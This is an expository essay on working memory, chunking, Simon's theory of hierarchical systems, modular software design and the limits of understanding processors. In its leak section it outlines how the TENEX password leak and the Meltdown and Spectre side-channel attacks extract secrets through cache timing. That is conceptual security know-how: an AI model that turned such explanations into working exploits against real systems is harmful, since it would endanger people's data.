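To test this number, Zhong and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Miller and Selfridge asked people to recall strings of words that ranged from random lists to ordinary English. Zhong and colleagues estimated that the longest string people could recall perfectly grew as the strings became more like English, then levelled off at about eight words. Versions of the experiment in Danish and Hindi gave similar results. But Miller and Selfridge's participants made some mistakes even on the shortest strings, so Zhong and colleagues had to extend a fitted line back to the point where recall would have been perfect. English phrases also draw on what people already know, so this is a weak test of a theory about new groups.

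They also looked at recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients who were watching film clips. Some neurons fired at cuts between scenes, and about 130 milliseconds later the average activity of the others dipped and then rose again, as it does in the simulation when a label silences its items. Nobody knew what those other neurons represented. The model also has no mechanism for determining when a label switches on or off. Zhong and colleagues want more direct evidence that people form groups of groups in working memory.

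The formula applies to new material that a person holds briefly using only temporary labels, not to expertise. A learned chunk such as "CIA" has a stable place in long-term memory and can count as one item however much it contains. An expert can also leave one part of a familiar system and find it again later without keeping a label active. Faloon's 79 digits therefore don't contradict the formula, and it doesn't limit what someone can learn about a machine over several years. It is more relevant to a person's first few minutes with an unfamiliar machine and no paper for notes.

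### What a chunk hides

Chunking takes time and effort and occasionally leads to mistakes. A more serious problem for reasoning is that treating several variables as one hides how they relate to each other, as Halford and colleagues noted.

Some laptop chargers can supply up to 60 watts. Power is voltage multiplied by current, but someone checking whether such a charger is strong enough can ignore both and think of it as "60 watts". If the laptop uses 45 watts, 15 are left to charge its battery.

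Suppose the charger can run at 12 or 20 volts, and its cable can safely carry only four amps. Someone who thinks in watts will expect the battery to charge equally fast at either voltage. To see the difference, they have to break "60 watts" back into volts and amps. At 20 volts, 60 watts requires three amps, which the cable can carry, so the battery gets its 15 watts. At 12 volts, 60 watts would require five amps, but the cable's four-amp limit allows only 48 watts. The laptop takes 45 of those, so the battery gets three and charges a fifth as fast as it does at 20 volts.

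The full problem relates five variables (the voltage, the current, the charger's power, the laptop's use and the battery's share), which is more than people can usually consider together. But it can be split into two easy steps, first finding the power from the voltage and current, then subtracting what the laptop uses. Each step relates three variables, and the person can go back to thinking in watts after the first. The hard part is realising that the voltage matters, since nothing about "60 watts" suggests it. Someone who has used a chunk successfully for years may be especially slow to look inside it for the answer.

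Anyone who looks can still find the charger's voltage, but some chunking loses information permanently. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who remembers "dairy, bread and fruit" instead of milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. The shorter list leaves room in memory for other things, but the shopper may forget the cheese.

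Soni and Frank built a simulated brain circuit that learned through reward when to store two similar colours as one blended colour. Networks that could blend colours did better overall than networks that could not, even when the latter had room for every colour. They explain that a network using fewer places more easily learns where to put things and where to find them again. They suggest that this may be one reason working memory is small. Human data also suggest that people blend more when they have more to remember.

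Blending works well when a small error matters little, as with shades of colour. It works less well for fault codes, because two codes that differ by a single digit can have unrelated causes.

### Why a name is not enough

*Visual chunking as a strategy for spatial thinking in STEM* (Stieff, Werner and colleagues, 2020) compares the strings "M ZK" and "M OK". The spacing groups two letters in both, but only "OK" is a unit that English readers already know. Grouping Z and K may not make the string easier to remember unless the reader already associates the two letters. Chemists have many chunks like "OK". For example, they see an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom as a hydroxyl group, which tells them how that part of the molecule is likely to behave.

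Layout helps a little before people know what it means. Stieff and colleagues found that even students who had never studied chemistry were better at noticing colour changes inside such groups of atoms than outside them. But the students were only looking for these changes, and they would not have known what a hydroxyl group does.

Engineers and programmers constantly invent names for groups of things, so it matters whether a new name makes reasoning easier immediately. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using made-up rules about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules in one version said which foods an alien would like in which circumstances, such as when it was sunny and the alien was calm, and those in the other said which medicines suited which symptoms. Participants could see the rules throughout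 three tasks: choosing something the rules recommended for an alien, checking a recommendation, and saying whether the verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, as most of the others had failed the practice questions. They varied the length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts, each a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. Going from one new concept to five added about 20 seconds to people's response time, while making the rules longer added about 10. Repeating conditions had little effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Complexity slowed people down in much the same way in all three tasks, though answering what would happen if a fact changed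 was the hardest task and led to the most mistakes.

In half of the rule sets with new concepts, Lage and colleagues defined each concept under a name and then used the name. In the other half, they wrote out the whole combination every time. People took about 8 seconds longer with the names in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medicine version, although the researchers had expected the names to help.

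This result is a reason to be wary of inventing terms in a short explanation. It isn't good evidence that names are useless, because the experiment removed the main advantages of a chunk. The names were new to people, and every question required them to use the definition of every concept, so they could never treat a concept as a unit and ignore its contents. Names may be more useful when people recognise the idea behind them. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out a program's answer faster.

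### How complex an explanation people can use

Several other experiments from this period, up to 2020, measured how well people could use an explanation of a computer's decisions. In 2017 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that predicted house prices, and varied the size of the model and whether people could see how it worked. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people were worse at predicting a model's output when the model was larger or its workings were hidden, even after seeing many examples.

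Shorter explanations are not always better, though. Kulesza and colleagues found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system. Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations made people rely too much on a medical advice system, while short ones made them trust it less.

An explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had a program learn rules for winning at noughts and crosses, then used the rules to teach people. They disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands so that people couldn't rely on experience. The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that gives them two lines with only one space left to fill and leaves their opponent with none, and the opponent can block only one of the two lines. The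 rule for winning in three moves contains the two-move rule and adds conditions about the positions along the way.

In the main comparison, 58 adults practised and saw the right answers, and half of them also saw explanations based on the rules. That half did better afterwards than the others on positions that could be won in two moves, but the explanations made no clear difference on positions that could be won in one. On positions that took three moves to win, people's scores fell after they saw the explanations. Ai and colleagues think this was because they had learned only part of the rule.

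Ai and colleagues propose that a useful explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window". It must be short enough for people to learn, and using it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. The three-move rule was too long, and the one-move rule was short but saved no effort, because anyone can look for a winning move directly.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai and colleagues based their estimate of how long a rule people could learn on what participants in the same experiments managed to write down, so the results did not test the estimate independently. A second comparison, with students, had seven people in one group and two in the other. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many people already played well. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching longer rules in small parts that build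 up to the whole, but they did not test whether this would have helped people learn the three-move rule.

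## Why hierarchy makes large systems understandable

A chunk saves effort only while a person can ignore what is inside it, and whether they can depends on the system as much as on the person. Someone can think of a laptop charger as "60 watts" until the voltage matters. In many large systems, people can safely ignore most details most of the time because the system is a hierarchy, made of parts that are themselves made of parts, down to some lowest level. A book, for example, has chapters, which have paragraphs, which have sentences. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems are often hierarchies and that this makes them much easier to understand.

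### The two watchmakers

Simon explained how such systems come into being with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes groups of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the group he was putting together.

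Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus completes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora completes a group of ten about nine times out of ten. Simon compared the two men by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself) to Tempus's one. But Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Since 20 × 20,000 / 111 is about 3,600, Tempus takes very roughly 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

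An exact calculation gives about 2,000. Let E(n) be the average number of parts a watchmaker has to handle before n of them are in place, and let p be the chance of a call. He has to get n − 1 parts in place and then add one more, and with probability p he loses everything at that point and starts again. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n),

which gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

When p is 0.01, Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora handles about 10.6 per group and 1,170 per watch, so Tempus handles about 2,000 times as many. The rough estimate is twice that ratio because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of his attempts succeed and take ten. At ten seconds per part, Hora needs just over three hours to finish a watch, and Tempus needs more than two years of eight-hour days.

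If the phone never rang, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora has to join 1,110 parts and subassemblies and Tempus only 1,000 parts. Hora's method is faster in practice because interruptions are common. People studying a machine have a similar problem, since they tend to lose track of details after a few steps. If they can reach a firm conclusion about ten parts and write it down, they will lose only a little work when their memory fails.

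Simon applied the same idea to solving problems. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 100^10 combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can confirm each dial's setting before finding the rest, and will need about 500 attempts on average.

The watchmakers show why hierarchical systems are quicker to build, but a system built in stages could still be hard to understand. If a gear in one of Hora's groups affected the gears in all the others, nobody could study that group on its own.

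### Rooms and cubicles

To explain when people can study parts separately, Simon described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and the partitions between the cubicles in each room let a lot through. At first, the cubicles all have different temperatures. A few hours later, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

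A matrix, or table of numbers, can describe this building by giving the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles. The example below uses invented numbers for four cubicles in a row, two in room A and two in room B. An entry of 1 means that a cubicle warms by one degree per hour for each degree by which the other cubicle is hotter.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
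| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large entries all lie in two square blocks, one for each room, and the entries outside the blocks are small or zero. A system like this is nearly decomposable, meaning that its components interact strongly within each part and weakly across parts.

In the short run, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, which in this building means through their average temperatures.

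Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 26 and 18 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 10. Three hours later, both cubicles in room A are at about 21.9 degrees and both in room B at about 12.1. Averaging each room's starting temperatures and ignoring heat flow through the wall between the rooms would have predicted this to within a fifth of a degree. Over the next two weeks, both rooms move to within half a degree of 17. A person needs only one thermometer per room to predict that slow change. If the two cubicles in room A had swapped starting temperatures, room B's temperature would have differed by only a few hundredths of a degree.

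Hierarchy saves much more work in a big system. If any two of 2,000 parts might affect each other, there are about two million pairs to consider. If the parts form 100 nearly independent groups of 20, there are 19,000 pairs of parts within the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, which together are about 1% as many.

Simon noted that very few conceivable matrices have this block pattern, but many systems in nature do. The bonds between atoms in a molecule, for example, are typically several times stronger than the bonds between molecules, so chemists can often treat a molecule as a unit. He also gave an exception. Most industries in an economy depend closely on only a few others, but nearly all depend on what households buy, so economists have to treat consumption separately.

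### Systems that may escape understanding

If people understand complex systems by studying their nearly independent parts, they may be unable to understand systems without such parts. Simon conjectured that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". He thought that analysing one would exceed human powers of memory and calculation, because it would require knowing in detail how its elementary parts interact.

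The world may look hierarchical only because people overlook everything in it that isn't. Simon did not try to settle this, though he thought the watchmaker argument gave some reason to expect real hierarchies. His conjecture is hard to test in nature because the non-hierarchical systems would be the ones people fail to notice. Machines make better test cases because people can list all their parts. For example, researchers can test whether a trained neural network is nearly decomposable.

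Even when a system has a hierarchy, people may miss the connections that cut across it. When asked to draw a face, most people draw its shape first, then the eyes, nose and mouth, and then details such as eyelids. Simon compared this to a written outline, which can show how the eyes relate to the mouth but not how an eyelid relates to a corner of the mouth. Unlike trained artists, untrained people tend to lose such relations when they draw.

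In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch agreed that hierarchy is essential to complex systems, but called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He wrote that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, so they do not nest neatly like Russian dolls. These connections are nonlinear, meaning their effects need not be in proportion to their causes.

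Suppose someone puts a thermostat in cubicle A1 and wires it to a heater in room B, so that the heater comes on whenever A1 falls below 20 degrees. The wire carries almost no heat, but a drop of a tenth of a degree in A1 can now warm room B by ten degrees. The average temperature of room A is no longer enough to predict what happens in room B. A measure of how strongly the parts usually affect each other could easily miss this connection.

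*Simon on complexity*, a review of the 1996 edition of Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*, makes a similar objection. Simon discussed chaos theory in that edition, including systems in which tiny initial differences grow large, but kept his view that complex systems are nearly decomposable.

Cilliers's objection is a sound warning, but its importance depends on how many connections cut across the hierarchy. If a building has one thermostat wire between cubicles in different rooms, a person can understand it by learning the hierarchy and one exception. With thousands of such wires, the hierarchy would help little. Engineers have an advantage over people who study natural systems, because somebody decided to install each wire and may have written it down.

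### Counting levels and groups

Suppose a system has N elementary parts and a person can deal with b things at a time. The person can group the parts into sets of b, then group those sets b at a time, and continue until a single group contains everything. One level covers b parts, two levels cover b², and L levels cover b^L, so N parts need log_b N levels, rounded up. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that a small working memory pushes mathematicians to arrange concepts in hierarchies.

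The number of groups follows from a different count. Each time the person makes a group, they replace b things with one, which leaves b − 1 fewer things. To get from N things to one, they have to make

(N − 1) / (b − 1)

groups. For Hora's watch, this is 999 / 9, or 111.

Adults can relate about four variables at once, so a reasonable group size is b = 4. The 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 processor then need six levels, since five cover only 1,024 parts and six cover 4,096. This gives about 1,170 groups. At ten seconds per group, which is very optimistic, a person could go through them all in a little over three hours.

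A system with 100 billion parts is about 28 million times larger but needs only 19 levels. To find out what one of its parts is for, someone can start at the top and open 19 groups in turn, which takes about three minutes at the same speed. Going through all of the roughly 33 billion groups would take more than 10,000 years without a break.

Larger groups reduce both numbers but are harder to understand, because more things can interact inside each one. For 100 billion parts, the figures are:

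| Things per group | Levels | Groups | Pairs of things in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 100 billion | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 33 billion | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 billion | 45 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 billion | 4,950 |

Hierarchy also reduces the number of interactions that someone has to consider. Without groups, N parts have N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 6.2 million for the 6502. A group of b things has b(b − 1)/2 pairs, and multiplying this by the number of groups gives

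b(N − 1) / 2,

or about 7,000 for the 6502 in groups of four. This holds only if the system is nearly decomposable, so that a person can treat each group as a unit when considering the level above.

With a hierarchy, the number of pairs of parts to consider grows in proportion to the number of parts, rather than with its square. Similarly, the computer scientist Dijkstra wrote in *The Humble Programmer* that he came to believe the effort of designing a program need only grow in proportion to its length, given good use of abstraction. He could find no fundamental reason why it must grow with the square of the length, as some had suggested. Even so, for a system with billions of parts, effort in proportion to size is far more than one person can manage.

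### Repeated parts

People can avoid most of this work when a system contains many copies of the same thing. Simon gave the example of a square of 64 letters, arranged in eight rows of eight. The square consists of 16 small blocks of four letters each, of only four kinds. These combine into four larger blocks, of only two kinds, which make up the whole square. Counting the square itself, there are 21 blocks, but a reader has to learn only seven. Each takes five symbols to describe, one for its name and four for its contents, so Simon could describe the whole square with 35 symbols.

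If all the groups at each level of the 100-billion-part system were identical, a person would have to study only one per level, or 19 in all. A machine that uniform could not do much, and useful machines fall somewhere between this case and one where every group is different. Suppose one had 100,000 different groups. At ten seconds each, a person could study them all in less than two weeks without a break. At a more realistic hour each, the work would take about 50 working years, which is feasible for a team but hardly for one person.

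Repeated parts make a system easier to understand only if they behave the same way wherever they are. The 64 stages of a long adder do, because only their inputs affect them. Two identical pieces of software may behave differently if another program changes the data of one while it runs. Simon observed that a system with no repetition or other pattern, the opposite extreme from the adder, is its own simplest description.

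How well people can understand a hierarchical system depends partly on its width, the number of things a person has to relate within a single group. Working memory limits this number directly, and adding people to a team doesn't help if each of them would still have to relate too many things at once. Understanding also depends on the number of different groups, which determines how much there is to learn. Larger teams, longer study and written notes do help with this.

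The third limit is depth, the number of levels between the smallest parts and the whole. Depth grows slowly, but every level requires someone to summarise the level below, and the summaries can be wrong. If each summary had a 1% chance of omitting something that mattered to a particular question, someone who relied on 19 of them in a row would have about a 17% chance of being misled. Dijkstra thought computing required unusually many levels. People understand walls in terms of bricks, bricks in terms of crystals and crystals in terms of molecules, and the scale shrinks by roughly a factor of ten at each step. A program may run for hours, although each of its basic steps takes less than a microsecond. That ratio is at least ten billion, enough for ten such levels, and he knew of no other technology that covered so wide a range.

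### How programmers keep parts separate

In a building, walls slow the flow of heat whether or not anyone is thinking about them. Software has few such barriers. Unless programmers or their tools prevent it, any part of a program can depend on the details of any other, so programmers have to create near-decomposability on purpose.

Dijkstra believed that programmers should divide problems into parts because their own minds are limited. A competent programmer, he said, knows the "strictly limited size of his own skull" and therefore avoids clever tricks. He made it an article of faith that people can solve a problem satisfactorily only if it can be divided neatly into parts. This is close to Simon's conjecture, but Dijkstra also advised programmers to look for a better division when one doesn't work.

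In *Programming Considered as a Human Activity*, Dijkstra describes a procedure in which the programmer completely specifies what each part should do, checks that the whole would work if every part met its specification, and then builds each part without regard to the others. This depends on what he calls the principle of non-interference, which requires that the programmer be able to check the whole from the specifications alone, without considering how the parts will be built.

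Programmers call the stated behaviour of a part its interface. An interface lets people use a part without knowing how it works inside. Everyday machines have interfaces too. For example, a driver can use the brake pedal without knowing whether the car has disc or drum brakes.

Some ways of dividing a program into parts with interfaces are much better than others, so division alone is not enough. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) showed this with a small program that makes an index. The program reads a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "Pride and Prejudice" produces "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". The program then sorts all the versions alphabetically, so that a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

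Most programmers would give each step of this program its own part, or module. One would read the lines, one would shift the words, one would sort, one would print, and another would run these in order. Each step leaves its results in memory for later steps to use. The modules are small and have definite interfaces, but these are detailed agreements about how to arrange data in memory. Every module's programmer has to know, for instance, that each memory cell holds four characters.

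Parnas proposed that each module should hide a design decision from the others, an approach called information hiding. One module stores the lines, and only its programmer needs to know how. The other modules read the text by calling functions, such as one that returns the third character of the second word of line five. Similarly, other modules can use the shifted lines as if the shifting module had stored them all, even if it computes them only on request. Parnas compared the two designs by listing decisions that programmers might later want to change and the modules they would have to rewrite under each design.

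| Possible change | Modules affected when each module is a step | Modules affected when each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A new input format | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping some lines outside main memory | All | Line storage |
| A new way of packing characters into memory | All | Line storage |
| Storing shifted lines in full instead of as an index | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
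| Sorting lines when needed instead of all at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

The same property helps people understand the program. In the design based on steps, someone who wants to understand the printing module also has to know something about the reading, shifting and sorting modules, because they determine what its tables look like. Parnas thought that people could understand that design only as a whole, unlike his own.

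He acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. His example was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, so it doesn't show how well information hiding works in very large programs. But the example does show that a program can have small modules and definite interfaces even when people can't understand its parts separately.

The two designs might produce exactly the same machine instructions. Parnas recommended using a programming tool to copy the contents of one module into another, because constant calls between modules would otherwise slow the program down. Programmers would still read and change the version with separate modules. Someone who had only the machine instructions might find no trace of the modules, so how easily people can understand a program depends partly on which version they have.

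Even careful designers can put too much into an interface. Parnas later noticed what he called a design error in his interface for the shifting module. It specified the order of the shifted lines, which nobody needed to know. This ruled out a simpler program in which the module produced the lines in alphabetical order, leaving nothing to sort.

### Leaks

An interface that specifies too little can also cause trouble. A leak occurs when hidden details of a part affect behaviour that its interface was supposed to determine. The four-digit adder can leak if one of its inputs is secret. Suppose an outsider can choose the other input and time the addition, but cannot see the sum. When the outsider adds 1, a carry passes through every 1 at the right-hand end of the secret number. If the timing shows that the carry passed through exactly three stages, the number must be 0111, or 7. The adder has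 still worked correctly, because its interface specifies the sum but not how long the addition takes.

*On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) describes a password leak from the 1970s. The TENEX operating system checked passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one. Attackers could place a guess in memory so that its first character was at the end of one block and the rest were in the next. If the system tried to read the next block, the first character was right. The attackers could then shift the guess by one character to test the second.

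There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter passwords, but someone who can test each letter separately needs at most 208 guesses. The leak, like the clicks of the faulty safe, helped a thief by dividing one very large problem into eight small ones. Engineers usually want to divide problems this way.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2018, researchers announced that most modern processors had leaks of this kind in one interface, the instruction set. A processor is usually defined as correct if every program gets the results that the instruction set specifies, however long they take. Hill and colleagues trace this definition to IBM's System/360 of 1964. It is a good example of information hiding because it lets engineers design faster processors that still run old programs, and programmers do not have to know how the new designs work.

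The leaks involved two techniques that make processors faster. One is to work ahead. A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for data from memory, so it predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. The other technique is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Neither technique changes the results of a program. But when a processor discards work it should not have done, the data it fetched for that work stays in the cache.

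*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker could use differences in memory access time to read the memory of the operating system's kernel, which ordinary programs aren't allowed to read. The attacker's program tries to read a protected byte, a number from 0 to 255. On the affected processors, the next instructions could start before the processor blocked the read. Those instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory and fetch the data there. The processor then blocks the forbidden read and discards the results, as it should, but the fetched data stays in the cache, where it can be read faster than the data in the other places. The program times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

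Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that an attacker could also exploit the processor's predictions. Programs often check that a requested position is within a list before fetching the item there. The attacker makes many valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then requests a position outside the list. The processor works ahead on the wrong prediction, fetches data from beyond the list and leaves a trace of it in the cache. The processor has no forbidden read to block, because the program under attack may read all of its own memory. Spectre is therefore harder to prevent, and it affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

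These processors were correct by the usual definition. Lipp and colleagues point out that the security problem is in the hardware that carries out the instruction set, not in the instruction set itself. People who knew only the instruction set could not have found the leaks, however well they knew it.

The hardware's designers missed them too. According to Hill and colleagues, researchers had known for at least a dozen years that processors could reveal information through timing, but many designers considered it a modest concern at most. They assumed that nobody outside the processor could observe work it had discarded. To discover the mistake, someone had to connect predictions, caches, timing and permissions, which people usually study separately. Once researchers had done so, they could explain the attack in three short steps: prepare the cache, get the processor to fetch something that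 depends on the secret, and measure which data is fast to read.

Cilliers suggested that it may be best to think of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time, and these processors are a good example. Someone can ignore the cache completely when predicting a program's result, but not when checking whether the program will leak secret data. A system may be nearly decomposable for one question and not for another, so an interface that has worked for decades may still fail when people ask a new question about the system.

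An obvious remedy is to extend the interface. Hill, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today, says the current definition is the most important interface between software and hardware but is inadequate to protect information. Kocher and colleagues want instruction sets to specify which information a processor may reveal. A rule that timing must never depend on protected data would be short enough for programmers to use, but a complete account of timing would be too long because it would have to describe the cache, the predictions and much else that the interface is meant to hide.

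Such a rule is hard to satisfy without making processors slower, and researchers were still finding new leaks in 2026. In August, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that processors with a different, openly published instruction set were vulnerable to all the major forms of Spectre. The same month, Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* described a way around some of Intel's and AMD's defences. These defences clear or isolate the stored predictions before sensitive code runs, but an attacker can insert new ones in the brief gap before the processor next uses its predictions. On one AMD processor, this gap was two instructions long.

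Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported another attack in September. It affects software that writes new instructions while it runs, as web browsers do. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* explains that such software may delete some instructions and put others in the same place in memory, while the processor still makes predictions based on the old ones. Software that reuses memory this way follows the instruction set correctly, and its programmers would have had no reason to think about the processor's predictions.

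## How far people understand processors

The Intel 4004, the first microprocessor (a whole processor on one chip), went on sale in 1971 and was small enough for one person to understand completely. It had 2,300 transistors on a chip about one-eighth by one-sixth of an inch, according to *Engineering and the Advancement of Human Welfare* (National Academies Press). Engineers drew its layout by hand at several hundred times its final size, so somebody had to think about the position of every transistor and wire. A small team drew the MOS 6502 the same way a few years later.

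The 4004 also moved some complexity out of the circuits. A Japanese calculator company had wanted 12 chips, each with a single function. The engineer who got the job instead designed one general-purpose chip that performed all 12 functions by following instructions in a memory chip. People could now understand a processor without knowing its intended use, but to understand the calculator they also had to understand its program.

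Intel's later i486 had 1.18 million transistors, and by 2016 some processors had more than seven billion, according to EEJournal's *Magnitudes of Mystery*. The table shows how long a person would need just to look at each transistor once, at one per second for eight hours every day.

| Processor | Transistors | Time to look at each one |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 38 minutes |
| MOS 6502 | 3,510 | 59 minutes |
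| Intel i486 | 1.18 million | 41 days |
| Large processor in 2016 | 7 billion | about 670 years |
| Nvidia Vera (2026) | 227 billion | about 21,600 years |

### What designers stopped looking at

In the 1970s, chip designers had to learn a long list of rules for each manufacturing process about how narrow a wire could be and how close two wires could come. In a 1980 textbook, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway replaced these lists with a short set of rules based on a single length, λ (lambda). A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and at least 3λ from the next one. If λ was two micrometres, the wire had to be at least six micrometres wide. When the factory improved, designers could keep the same drawing and use a smaller λ.

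The rules wasted some space, because a particular factory might have been able to make narrower wires. But they gave designers a simple interface to the factory, so students who knew little about manufacturing could design working chips.

Designers still drew the shapes themselves, but chips soon had too many shapes to draw this way. EEJournal describes how software took over this work. Engineers began to draw diagrams of gates on a screen, and programs simulated the gates and laid them out. Later, engineers stopped choosing most of the gates too. They wrote a text description of what data the chip should store and how the data should change at each tick of its clock, and a program turned the description into gates, a step called logic synthesis.

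An engineer who needs an adder can now write the equivalent of "sum = a + b". The software may produce a ripple-carry adder, like the row of identical stages described earlier, or, if that would be too slow, a larger circuit that works out several carries at once. In Marr's terms, the engineer has said what to compute and left the procedure to the software. Other programs then place the gates and route the wires, and they may change the logic again to make the chip faster. Design teams also buy large blocks of circuitry ready-made and may never see how they work inside.

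According to an opinion piece in EEJournal, nobody designed modern digital hardware at a detailed level, and most experts probably could not say for sure what an arbitrary group of transistors in a finished layout does. The piece is surely right that nobody has looked at most of a large chip.

Engineers no longer examine every part of a processor, but they can often still understand a small part when they need to. If the design software worked correctly and its records exist, an engineer who has them and the processor's written description can often trace a gate back to the line that produced it.

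Chip designers have to take their design software partly on trust. An EEJournal article points out that a few dozen unwanted gates among tens of millions could escape notice, especially if the same company supplied both the program that designed the chip and the one that checked it. The article offers no evidence that this has ever happened. When it appeared, three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor) sold most of both kinds of program. The programs have several million lines of code, and the article argues that nobody completely understands them either.

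### Memory cells and copied cores

There is less to learn than the raw counts suggest, because much of a large chip consists of copies. The i486 had a cache of 8 kilobytes, or 65,536 bits. At the usual six transistors per bit, it would need about 393,000 transistors, a third of the chip's total. Someone who understands one six-transistor cell understands all of them, even in a megabyte of cache, which takes about 50 million transistors.

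Designers copy much larger units too. Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores of the same design, each able to run programs by itself. Even if the cores took up the whole chip, each would have only about 2.6 billion transistors, and many of those would be memory cells. The rest is still far too much for one person to understand. The circuits that control when each part acts are much less regular than memory, so copying saves less effort there.

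### Bugs found after release

Even the 6502 has a well-known design bug. Its memory is divided into 256-byte pages, and one of its jump instructions reads a two-byte address from memory. If the first byte is the last on a page, the processor should read the second from the start of the next page. Instead it goes back to the start of the same page, because it adds one to the position within the page without carrying into the page number. Programmers learned not to store such an address across two pages. A small team had drawn every transistor involved, so people can make mistakes even in a chip small enough to understand completely.

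Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, had a much rarer bug. The chip calculated the digits of a quotient using a built-in table, and five of the table's roughly one thousand entries were missing. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong answers in 1994 while doing research on prime numbers. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gives about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong. It eventually offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for this.

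Intel's engineers understood the method of division, but even perfect knowledge of the method would not have let someone predict the chip's wrong answers. The method has a short description, like the adder, but the table is a long list in which every entry has to be individually correct.

Nobody can test every possible division, and rare bugs are especially hard to find before a chip exists. A finished Pentium could do more than a million divisions a second, so random tests might have found its division bug within hours if something else had checked the answers. Simulations of an unfinished design run thousands of times more slowly. Chip companies have since relied more on mathematical proof to check arithmetic circuits.

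Some flaws in processors go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for them. EEJournal notes that engineers can check whether a chip does what they want and avoids what they have forbidden, but are unlikely to discover that it does something they never considered. This is why the leaks behind Meltdown and Spectre lasted for years.

### Three games on a simulated 6502

Engineers who investigate a bug have the processor's design. Understanding a chip without its design is harder, and biologists face the same problem with the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 processor. Engineers already know how the 6502 works, so readers can check the results against that knowledge.

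A processor like this repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals. These signals control the registers, which each store a number, and the arithmetic unit, which can add two numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain gates, and the gates contain transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would uncover this hierarchy.

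*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* treats the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the processor's "behaviours". The simulation covered ten seconds of each game, in which the processor only started it up. Nobody played the games because the simulator was too slow and had no circuits for a joystick.

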